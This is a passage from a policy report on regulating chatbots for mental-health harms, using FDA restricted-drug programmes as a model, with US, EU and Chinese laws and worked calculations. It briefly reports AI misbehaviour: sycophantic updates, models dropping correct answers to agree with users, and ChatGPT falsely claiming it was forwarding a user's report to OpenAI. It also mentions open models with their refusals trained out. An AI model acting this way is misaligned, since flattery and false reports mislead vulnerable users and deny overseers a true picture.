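3. The share of bad replies matches OpenAI's own tests, at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
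4. Multiplying these month by month gives 2.4 million conversations with a bad reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Bad conversations therefore rose by about two-thirds, while their share of all such conversations fell from 60% to 33%. With rough allowances for error, the researchers put the chance that the trend is "mitigating" at 59% and the chance that it is "escalating" at 10%. In the remaining cases, the data are inconclusive.

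Separating harm from use is clearly right, but the numbers are not very reliable. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so 4 million is probably far too high. The researchers also applied a share measured once, in October 2025, to every month of both years, so their "exposure" changes only with the number of users. A bad reply also doesn't necessarily injure the user. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation comes almost entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models.

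Companies could improve on this with little effort. OpenAI's weekly figures would be far more useful if the company published them every quarter for each model, using the same definitions each time, and if Google and Anthropic did the same.

### Outside tests and the effect of updates

Independent researchers could check the companies' figures if they could test the products that people actually use. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried this with health questions, using invented users who differed in location, beliefs and circumstances, and ran into five obstacles:

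- Simple factual questions got steady answers, which hid the flattery that can develop over a long conversation.
- The researchers couldn't tell which details about a user affected the replies, and couldn't always reset a chatbot to a clean start.
- Terms of service, usage limits and bot detection prevented large-scale testing through the ordinary website.
- Checking accuracy missed problems of tone and omission, while AI judges may share the faults of the models they grade.
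- The products changed without a traceable version number, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

Gorijavolu and colleagues conclude that no reliable method of independent evaluation exists. That seems a little too strong, since audits with simulated users have found large differences between models. But many audits test models through the developer interface, which may lack the memory, routing and safety filters of the consumer app. Gorijavolu and colleagues want companies to publish version numbers and meaningful change lists, and to promise not to punish researchers who test responsibly. Neither step would burden the companies much.

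The last obstacle is the most serious because each update makes some of the earlier evidence out of date. Even if the model stays the same, a change to its hidden instructions or safety filters can mean that an earlier finding now overstates or understates the harm.

A large user base partly makes up for how briefly each version is in use. A product with a billion weekly users would produce about a thousand cases of a one-in-a-million harm, so a version that lasts only a month still reaches more than enough people, but there is no way to find out which of them came to harm. Slow harms are harder to trace to one version, because someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year may have talked to four different models. A company can at least rerun the same simulated conversations on every new version before release. When the model changes, evidence about a rule, such as a limit on overnight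 sessions, may also hold up better than evidence about how a model replies.

### Experiments that a chatbot company can run

A drug company can rarely test a restricted programme against no programme. FDA requires safe-use elements only when the drug would be unacceptable without them, so a control group would get the drug under conditions that FDA has judged too dangerous. At best, researchers can compare versions of a programme, as the mifepristone trial did by changing when patients signed a form. No such rule applies to chatbots, and a company can change what each account sees, so it could compare restricted accounts with unrestricted ones.

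The simplest design is a staged rollout. The company puts accounts in random order and switches on a new safeguard for a few per cent of them each week, so that the accounts still waiting serve as a comparison. This takes almost no extra work, because companies often release features gradually anyway. But it only helps if the company measures harm, not just whether users like the change. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 on a small share of users before the full release, and later explained that those users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

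A company can also assign users to different safeguards at random and keep the groups separate for longer. Suppose 20% of flagged users who see a standard helpline message contact someone by the next day, and the company hopes a better message will raise this to 22%. It would need about 6,500 answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and ChatGPT has more than a million such users a week.

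Measuring deaths would be far harder. If flagged users died by suicide at the rate quoted earlier for people at high risk, three or four in a hundred over two years, a one-month test would need about a million people in each group to detect a 10% reduction. ChatGPT might have enough users, but OpenAI doesn't know which of them have died. To find out, it would have to match accounts to death records, and it would then know exactly who had written about suicide. It would be more acceptable to recruit a panel of volunteers who agree in advance to follow-up and to the use of their health records, though volunteers may differ from other users.

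Where random assignment isn't possible, for instance because a law takes effect in one country, researchers can compare changes across regions. Say the share of users who report losing sleep to a chatbot falls from 5.0% to 4.2% in a country that limits overnight sessions, and from 5.1% to 4.9% in a neighbouring country that doesn't. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

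(4.2 − 5.0) − (4.9 − 5.1) = −0.6 percentage points.

This assumes the two countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if, say, the law followed a widely reported death in only one of them. The clozapine survey proposes a similar comparison between countries with different rules on blood tests.

In all three designs, the company should follow people, not just accounts. A user who dislikes a new safeguard may move to another chatbot, and the company's records would then show one fewer person in crisis.

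### Is it ethical to randomise safety?

Many people would object to an experiment on suicidal users, and a Facebook experiment shows what can go wrong. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the emotional tone of the posts shown to 689,003 people to see whether their own posts became gloomier, and relied on its terms of use as consent. The results, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, caused a public outcry. American rules on human research mainly cover federally funded studies and medical products, so a company can often run such a test without outside review.

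The most obvious objection is that the control group goes without protection. If there is already good evidence that the safeguard works, the objection is right and everyone should have it. But hardly anyone has tested the safeguards for chatbots, and some may do harm, as an abrupt refusal might. A company that gives everyone an untested safeguard at once is also experimenting on its users, but it learns much less. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone, but that reaction is not a good reason to avoid comparisons.

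Consent is a harder problem. Someone in a crisis can't weigh up a request to join a study, and asking might do harm. A company could ask all adults for consent when they open an account, let them leave at any time, and keep minors out unless they and their parents agree. It should compare two plausible forms of help, so that no one goes without. As in a drug trial, an independent board should see the results as they come in and be able to stop the test. The company should also register its plan beforehand and commit to publishing the outcome. Otherwise it will be tempted to report only the safeguards that worked, or the ones that kept people chatting.

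## Who can impose a restricted programme on a chatbot, and what happens when users switch

A chatbot company can adopt safeguards by choice and drop them when they drive users away. A regulator can make them compulsory only if it has legal power over the company. Even compulsory safeguards achieve little if users can easily move to a product without them.

### How FDA binds a drug's whole supply chain

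American states license doctors and pharmacists, so FDA controls them indirectly, through the manufacturer. A company can't sell a new drug until FDA approves it, and can't ship a drug that needs a REMS if it is breaking the programme's terms. Fines are up to $250,000 per violation at first, and can reach $10 million if the violations continue. So the manufacturer supplies only certified pharmacies, and they refuse patients who haven't met the conditions. It helps that few companies make any one drug, and that a pharmacist who supplies it illegally can lose their licence.

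No American law requires anyone to get approval before releasing a general-purpose chatbot or to hold a licence to provide one. Restricting access through suppliers is more promising, because a handful of companies serve most users and Apple and Google run the main app stores for phones. But people can also reach chatbots through a web browser, and once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can offer it to the public.

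### Is a health chatbot already a medical device?

The FDA would have much more power over chatbots if they were medical devices. The law lets it require a practitioner's authorisation for a device's use, or set other conditions, if it can't otherwise be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective. This power is the nearest equivalent to a REMS. A product counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so the dispute is about what "intended use" means.

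The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* argues that ChatGPT Health already qualifies as a medical device. OpenAI launched the service in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. But the FDA can also infer intent from a product's design and from what the maker knows about its customers, and OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms. By this argument, if the product doesn't stop people from using it to diagnose themselves, diagnosis is one of its intended uses.

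That last step is the weakest, because it would also apply to a search engine. Under FDA's 2021 rule on intended use, a maker's knowledge that doctors use an authorised device for something else doesn't by itself create a new intended use. The argument is stronger for a service built around medical records than for ordinary ChatGPT.

The best argument against regulation comes from Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, which points out that wellness chatbots such as Ash and Wysa offer coping skills and a listener, and disclaim any treatment. In 2016, Congress also excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease from the definition of a device. Regulation would add costs, starting with an annual registration fee of $11,423, and would raise prices for people who can't find a therapist. But Reason also cites the Therabot trial as proof that such products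 help, and a company that advertised a fall in depression symptoms would be claiming to treat a disease.

FDA has mostly sided with the second view. Its January 2026 guidance treats claims to promote relaxation or manage stress as general wellness, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said of information tools like ChatGPT that "we're not going to outrun that lion". According to RAPS, he also said FDA would get out of the way of "consumer grade" products, as opposed to those marketed as "medical grade".

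In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper leaves open which software counts as a device, and formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper changes no policy and doesn't address whether FDA would need new legal powers. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asks FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools outside the statutory definition. Generation Patient, a patient group, told MedTech Dive that it wants more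 oversight of chatbots and companions, however companies market them.

The FDA does not currently regulate commercial chatbots. Even if it regulated a therapy chatbot built on GPT or Claude, it would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying model.

### What the states require

States have moved faster. The late-August edition of the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 enacted laws in 15 states.

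California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the model for many of them. California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out its duties. A companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator has a protocol that prevents content about suicide and self-harm and refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must remind users it knows to be minors every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

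Whether such laws apply to ChatGPT depends on how they define a companion chatbot. California's definition covers a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The legal test is what the system can do, and ChatGPT can do both, although the committee contrasts companion chatbots with "general-purpose models like ChatGPT". The legislature also named its next law, SB 1119, after the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI.

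Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children* lists what it requires:

- an age signal from the user's device or app store
- a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot
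- time limits and limits on memory that only a parent can change
- notice to a parent if a child credibly threatens imminent self-harm
- independent audits, with the results going to the state attorney general.

This comes much closer to a restricted programme than SB 243 does. The audits also address the main fault of the fentanyl programme, which left manufacturers to look for their own violations. The age signal resembles the "child flag" that Ambrose proposed, though here the law requires the chatbot company to act on it. An April draft would have let companies skip the age check if they gave every user the protections meant for children.

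New York has two laws on companion chatbots. The first, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis protocol and a notice that the chatbot isn't human, shown at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and claiming to have emotions. Penalties can include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), which gives the state something like the FDA's threat to withdraw a drug. Companies must offer several ways to prove age, at least one without government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

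Illinois restricts a service instead of a type of product. Since August 2025, nobody there may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own. Nevada and Utah also limit AI therapy, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*. Tennessee has barred AI from posing as a licensed mental health professional since July 2026. These laws share the weakness of a prescription rule, because a company can largely avoid them by never calling its chatbot a therapist, while people go on using it as one.

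Oregon and Washington have companion chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's law requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts and interrupt the conversation with a referral. It also lets users sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)). Laws in Idaho and Nebraska follow in July.

### Europe, China and the tools compared

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that used guilt to keep a lonely teenager talking might break this rule, though a regulator would have to show the link to harm. Since August 2026, the Act has also required companies to tell people they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. It doesn't require a crisis protocol for ordinary chatbots.

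China's internet regulator proposed strict rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. Under the draft, a person would have to take over the conversation when a user says they intend to kill or harm themselves, and notify a guardian or emergency contact. Companies would have to watch for signs of dependence and interrupt users after two hours of continuous use. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use chatbots for emotional companionship.

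| Rules | Disclosure | Crisis protocol | Age check | Reporting | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | If users could be misled; every 3 hours for known minors | Yes | No | Yearly, from July 2027 | No |
| California SB 1119 | Adds to SB 243 | Yes | Signal from device or app store | Audits and incident reports | Notice to parents |
| New York's companion laws | At the start and every 3 hours | Yes | From January 2027 | None in the 2025 law | None in the 2025 law |
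| Illinois therapy law | Patient consent for some uses of AI | No | No | No | A licensed professional must provide the therapy |
| EU AI Act | Unless obvious | No | No | Serious incidents, for the most powerful models | No, for ordinary chatbots |
| China's 2025 draft | Yes, plus a prompt after 2 hours | Yes | Identify minors; guardian's consent | Safety assessments for large services | A person takes over |

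Disclosure is the most common tool and, given the weak evidence for repeated reminders, probably the least effective. Of the 16 laws in Gluck and Fryc's tracker, 12 require reminders at fixed intervals, telling users either that the chatbot isn't human or that they should take a break. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington require hourly reminders for minors. Lawmakers have probably chosen reminders because they are cheap and easy to check. China's requirement for human intervention is the most ambitious and the hardest for a service with hundreds of millions of users to meet.

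### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Federal rules could replace this patchwork, but Congress has not agreed on any. The CHATBOT Act, from senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require AI companies to build "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots (Axios, *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*, 2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package of child-safety bills that includes family accounts. The House version, passed in June, lacks the Senate version's legal duty to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

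A federal law could also weaken existing protections. In June, negotiators discussed trading child-safety rules for limits on state AI laws (Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*). A December 2025 executive order had already authorised the Justice Department to challenge state laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, doesn't approve products but can act against unfair or deceptive ones. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Such orders only gather information, but settlements can impose safeguards. In 2024 the FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app, of deceiving teenagers, and the settlement barred the company from offering the app to anyone under 18. A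 court order or settlement could impose a similar condition on one chatbot. Eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws in October 2026, and an order or settlement there may be the quickest way to a binding programme, though it would cover only OpenAI.

### The free speech objection

American courts would ask whether restricting a chatbot restricts speech, because users write to it and read its replies, and the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing for mail it classed as communist propaganda, because having to ask would deter them. A rule that made adults prove they were mentally well before discussing politics or religion with a chatbot would face the same objection, and the health check would add embarrassment.

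Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed a suit against Character.AI over the 14-year-old's death to go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court ruled on whether the output was speech.

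Two Supreme Court rulings suggest how courts might treat limits on minors' use of chatbots. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check ages, and accepted some burden on adults as a side effect. But minors have no constitutional right to see that material, whereas most of what they discuss with chatbots is lawful for them. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the research showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. Most of the evidence about chatbots and mental illness has the same limitation, so a court could reject restrictions on chatbots partly for the same reason.

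One reply is that many safeguards regulate a product's design, not ideas. Time limits apply whatever the topic, and a rule against chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving suppresses no opinion. This reply is weaker for New York's bans on flattery and on chatbots that claim to have opinions. Justine Gluck told Levy that some of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company unsure where that line is may make its chatbot cold towards every teenager. It is safer for states to require factual notices and crisis referrals, and to prove that stricter rules are justified before imposing them.

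### Privacy and compelled monitoring

Compulsory monitoring raises a separate issue under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government but not by private companies. OpenAI can therefore scan its users' messages for signs of suicide without violating it, but if a state orders the scanning, a court could treat the company as the state's agent. Federal law avoids this problem for images of child sexual abuse by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A law requiring scans for signs of suicide would be legally safer if the results led to an offer of help and never reached the police.

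Users also have reason to doubt that their conversations will stay private. In May 2025, a court hearing the New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including those users had deleted. The order lasted until September. A law could address this worry by banning other uses of crisis flags and setting a short deadline for deleting them, as New York does for age data.

### Do users switch?

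The best evidence of what people do when they lose a chatbot comes from Italy. In 2023 its privacy regulator objected to ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks also rose.

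Age checks on pornography show a similar pattern. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) compared American states with and without such laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest one that didn't rose by 48%. Searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. These percentages are changes in searches from different starting points, so the similar fall and rise for the two sites don't mean that nearly everyone switched. The figures also don't separate minors from adults.

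Neither study followed people who were attached to a companion chatbot. These people might search harder for a replacement, or find that no other chatbot felt like the one they lost.

Drug policy shows that users can switch to a more dangerous product. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a strong opioid, changed the pill to make it harder to crush and inject. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) estimated in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* that each opioid death this prevented was replaced by a heroin death. The users were often addicted, and heroin was already for sale.

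But small obstacles can save lives even when they are easy to get around. In 1998 Britain limited the size of packs of paracetamol, a painkiller that is deadly in overdose. Anyone could still buy more at a second shop, but Hawton and colleagues (2013) estimated that deaths from paracetamol poisoning fell by 43% over the following 11 years. Many suicidal crises are short, so a delay can be enough to prevent a death. Switching to a second chatbot, though, takes much less time than going to a second shop or waiting days for an imported drug.

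### Accounts without safeguards and models at home

Often the easiest way for users to get around a safeguard is to open a new account in the same app or, where the company allows it, to use the app without an account. Companies can prevent the second workaround by giving anonymous users the stricter version.

Open-weight models are harder to control. Running one at home takes a reasonably powerful computer and some patience, but there is then no age check, no crisis monitor and no company that can correct a dangerous fault. Hobbyists also share versions with the refusals trained out. Few people in a crisis are likely to set up such a model themselves. They are more likely to use one through a small company's companion app, where it looks like any other chatbot. An April draft of SB 1119 defined an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in California, which would include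 that company, but the state would struggle to enforce the law against a developer abroad. App stores and payment firms could refuse to deal with that developer, which would at least make the app harder to find.

### How much switching cancels the benefit?

Set the harm that a group of users would suffer without any restriction at 1. A safeguard cuts harm by a share *e* among those who stay. A share *s* leave for another product that is *m* times as risky. The harm afterwards is

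(1 − *s*)(1 − *e*) + *sm*.

Judged on harm alone, the safeguard stops being worthwhile once *s* reaches *e*/(*e* + *m* − 1). For refusing everyone in the group, *e* is 1 because nobody stays. The table compares refusal with a hypothetical safeguard that cuts harm by 40%.

| Risk of the other product | Switching that cancels the safeguard | Switching that cancels refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 100% | 100% |
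| Twice as high | 29% | 50% |
| Three times as high | 17% | 33% |
| Five times as high | 9% | 20% |

Refusing users can still reduce harm at a higher rate of switching than a safeguard can, but it also causes far more switching. If the other product is twice as risky and 60% of refused users switch to it, harm rises to 1.2 times its original level. If the safeguard drives away only 10%, harm falls to 0.74 times that level. Actual harm could be higher if the people who leave are those most at risk, as attached users may be.

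Nobody has measured *m*. In the test by Brewster and colleagues, companion chatbots responded inappropriately to a teenager in trouble more than four times as often as general-purpose ones. Inappropriate responses don't necessarily cause harm, but a programme that pushed even a fifth of its vulnerable users towards such companions could easily do more harm than good. A regulator should therefore apply the same basic safeguards to every chatbot that people use for company, starting with the safeguards that annoy users least, and survey people who leave about where they went.

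## A worked example: a restricted programme for one chatbot

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot with 10 million adult users, and each month the chatbot causes 100 serious harms that would not otherwise have happened. These figures, and all others in this example, are assumptions unless credited to a named study.

### Naming the harm and the feature behind it

"Serious harm" here means a suicide, a suicide attempt, or a hospital admission for psychosis or mania. Emotional dependence alone does not count, because it is so much more common than these events that it would make up most of the cases.

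The company next has to decide which features of the chatbot cause the harm. Long, emotionally intense conversations with a chatbot that remembers the user are an obvious possible cause. The chatbot's manner and its memory are separate features, and the evidence about them differs.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. This correlation doesn't show that romantic messages prolong conversations, because very attached users may both talk longer and express romantic interest more often.

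A randomised trial gives better evidence about the effects of a chatbot's manner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to one model every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal workings so that it behaved like a friend to some people and was distant with others. For every 23 people given a friendly version, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Among people who discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one for every 11. The friendly manner had no detectable effect on emotional health, so the trial shows that it can cause attachment but doesn't show that it causes serious harm.

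Memory made little difference to attachment in that trial, but it may reinforce delusions by making chatbots more likely to agree with users. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested models on questions about which a simulated user had earlier expressed a mistaken view. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the whole earlier conversation, it abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one on 1.6% of moral questions. When it had notes from a commercial memory system instead, it did so on 40.2%. The notes tended to keep the user's opinion but omit the chatbot's correction. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report a median failure rate of 97% on a similar test of 18 models, though they had chosen examples that reliably caused failures.

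The company therefore no longer lets the chatbot declare love, claim to have feelings or tell users that only it understands them. It also adds the chatbot's own replies to its memory notes, a change that reduced the problem in work by Bensal and colleagues without making the model worse at recalling facts. Users would lose more if the company deleted the memory, because people like it. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, both groups of users wanted it to remember more of their earlier conversations.

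### Restricting the product or only the feature

The company compares three designs:

- **A check on everyone.** Each user fills in a mental health questionnaire, and those who seem at risk lose access.
- **Limits on the feature.** Everyone keeps the chatbot, with the changes to its manner and memory.
- **Monitoring and offers of help.** The chatbot stays as it was, but software looks for signs of a crisis and the chatbot offers help.

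"At-risk users" below are the people who would be harmed if nothing changed. Anyone who switches to another chatbot faces twice the risk there.

| Assumption | Check on everyone | Limits on the feature | Monitoring and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost, including burden | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Effect on at-risk users | Refuses half of them | Prevents 40% of harm among those who stay | Prevents 15% of harm |
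| At-risk users who switch | 40% of those refused | 5% | None |
| Resulting harms a month, on any chatbot | 90 | 67 | 85 |

The 40% figure assumes that the feature plays a part in 60 of the 100 harms and that the limits prevent two-thirds of those. With the limits, the 95% of at-risk users who stay suffer 57 harms and the 5% who leave suffer 10, for a total of 67. The check misses 50 people who then come to harm. Of the 50 it refuses, 20 switch and face double the risk, which adds 40 harms.

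The 2% loss of benefit has some support, because participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the friendly versions no more helpful than the distant ones. The 5% for switching is a guess. In *Living with AI Companions*, people who used Character.AI more intensively were more likely to still be using it at the follow-up, so the heaviest users may not leave easily. But that study did not test what happens when a company takes something away.

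To apply the decision rule, we count the average user's benefit from one month of the chatbot as 1 unit and each serious harm as a loss of 50,000 units. If a month is worth $20 to the average user, each harm counts as a loss of $1 million. Open release is worth 10 million − 5 million = 5 million units a month. Release with the limits is worth 9.8 million − (67 × 50,000) = 6.45 million. Withdrawal is worth nothing if 40% of users switch, because they would gain 4 million units of benefit elsewhere but lose 4 million from the 80 harms they suffered there.

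The next table gives each design's value in millions of units, first with the original assumptions and then with one design's assumptions changed.

| Change | Check on everyone | Limits on the feature | Monitoring and help | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 6.45 | 5.70 | Limits |
| Limits lose 15% of the benefit | 4.50 | 5.15 | 5.70 | Monitoring |
| Limits make 20% of at-risk users switch | 4.50 | 5.40 | 5.70 | Monitoring |
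| Check loses 2% of the benefit, and nobody refused switches | 7.30 | 6.45 | 5.70 | Check |

The limits are better than monitoring unless they reduce the benefit by more than about 9.5% or make more than about 16% of at-risk users switch. If more than about 26% switch, they are also worse than open release. The check is worse than open release even with the original assumptions. It is the better choice only when it imposes little burden and people can't get the product elsewhere, as is roughly true of the pregnancy test for isotretinoin.

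The value placed on a serious harm matters less here. The limits are better than monitoring as long as one such harm outweighs about 8,300 months of use, which is far below the 50,000 assumed.

The company can also run the limits and the monitoring together. If their effects don't overlap, harm falls to about 58 a month and the value rises to 6.83 million. It should start them at different times, though, or it won't know which one worked.

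### Choosing the check, the trigger and the message

The programme checks users only for age. A check for vulnerability would mostly flag people who are in no danger, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. Heavy attachment is also too poor a predictor of harm. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 15,000 users of this chatbot would show signs of it in a given week. Even if all 100 harms happened to these users, fewer than 1 in 100 of them would be seriously harmed in a given month.

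The limits on manner apply to all users at all times, so they don't depend on detecting who is ill. The company makes an exception for fiction, because a novelist may need a character who declares love. But one participant in the study by Moore and colleagues began by writing fiction and came to believe that a character was sentient, so the chatbot drops the role if the user starts treating the story as real.

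Monitoring needs a trigger, and session length is probably a poor one. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, frequency of chatbot use and changes in use seemed to indicate dependence better than session length did. No single sign is likely to be enough. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, of which 22.7% mentioned intensive use and 15.7% mentioned lost sleep, though people may have left such details out. The company's software therefore checks for a combination of signs, such as daily use that has doubled within two weeks, several nights of chatting after midnight, and talk of a special mission.

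The software will make mistakes. In the logs collected by Moore and colleagues, an AI model marked 81 messages as suicidal, and the researchers agreed with 69 of those labels. Every user in that study reported harm, so the share of correct flags would be lower among ordinary users. In this programme, a flag leads only to an offer of help unless a trained reviewer agrees that the case is urgent.

Somebody also has to act on the flags. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) examines the transcript of the man who believed he had invented a groundbreaking formula, and reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. When the man tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review. The company in this example gives users a button for reporting problems to a person, and trains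 the chatbot to direct users to it.

Users need to hear about the limits before they take effect. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had relied on a companion chatbot for more than a year. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected, went through something like grief and stopped using it. So the company gives a month's notice, explains the reason and phases the change in. The company also avoids making the chatbot cold. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of participants who chose to say goodbye to the most distant version of the chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

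### Setting the target and the way out

FDA's draft guidance on REMS design advises companies to choose a main indicator in advance, with a baseline and a threshold for success. It also separates whether a programme does what its designers intended from whether patients' health improves. The chatbot company needs a measure of each:

- **Whether the limits work as designed.** In a random sample of long emotional conversations, the share in which the chatbot declares love or claims feelings should fall from 20% to under 2%.
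- **Whether people are safer.** Serious harms should fall by 30%, from 100 to 70 a month. The count includes people who have left for another chatbot.

The company tracks harm per million users as well as the total, in case the number of users grows. After three months it decides what to do next.

| | Harm has fallen as planned | Harm has not fallen |
|---|---|---|
| The limits work as designed | Keep them for a year, then test looser ones | Redesign them, since they probably target the wrong feature |
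| The limits do not work as designed | Find out what else caused the fall, and consider ending them | Repair them before adding stricter ones |

If repaired limits still don't reduce harm, the company tightens them, for instance by ending long overnight conversations. To test looser limits, it asks for volunteers, gives a random tenth of them the looser limits, and compares them with another random tenth who keep the existing ones. If harm doesn't rise, the company loosens the limits for everyone and later repeats the test with no limits. The programme expires after three years unless the company can show that it still prevents harm.

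### How long it takes to detect a 30% fall

Even if nothing changes, the monthly count will vary by chance. When rare events happen independently, the variance of the count equals its average. With an average of 100, the standard deviation is √100 = 10, so counts of 90 or 110 would not be unusual.

The company can compare the month before the limits with the month after. The expected fall is 100 − 70 = 30, and the standard deviation of the difference is √(100 + 70), or about 13. A fall of 30 is therefore 2.3 standard deviations, above the 1.96 needed at the 5% significance level. So one month on each side can be enough to detect the fall if the company counts every case.

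Now suppose that only 5% of cases reach the company. It sees an average of 5 a month before and 3.5 after, and chance easily hides a difference of 1.5. If *a* and *b* are the monthly averages before and after, the number of months needed on each side is

*t* = 3.84(*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*)²,

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For 5 and 3.5 this gives 14.5, or 15 whole months on each side.

These are minimums, because the real counts may differ by less than expected. With 15 months on each side, the company would have only about an even chance of a significant result. To have an 80% chance, it would need to replace 3.84 with 7.85 in the formula.

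| Share of harms counted | Average monthly count | Minimum months on each side | Months for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100, then 70 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 50, then 35 | 2 | 3 |
| 20% | 20, then 14 | 4 | 8 |
| 5% | 5, then 3.5 | 15 | 30 |

The company's three-month deadline is therefore realistic only if it learns of at least half the harms. If only 5% were reported, it would need two and a half years of data from before the limits and another two and a half years from after them, and it would probably replace the model several times in that time.

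Two things could make detection slower still. A faulty update might hurt many people in the same week, and if such clusters doubled the variance, every detection time in the table would roughly double. Publicity about the programme might raise the share of cases reported from 5% to about 7%, and a 30% fall in harm would then leave the count at 5 reports a month.

The biggest difficulty is knowing which cases the chatbot caused. Suppose the company counts every case but can't distinguish the chatbot's 100 a month from 1,000 similar ones that would have happened anyway. With the restrictions, the monthly total falls from 1,100 to 1,070, and the company needs at least ten months of data before and after the change, rather than one, to detect the drop. Detailed case reviews could shorten the wait, but reviewers will often disagree about the cause.

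### Early signs of failure

Because the harm count may take years to give an answer, the company should also look for earlier signs that the programme is failing:

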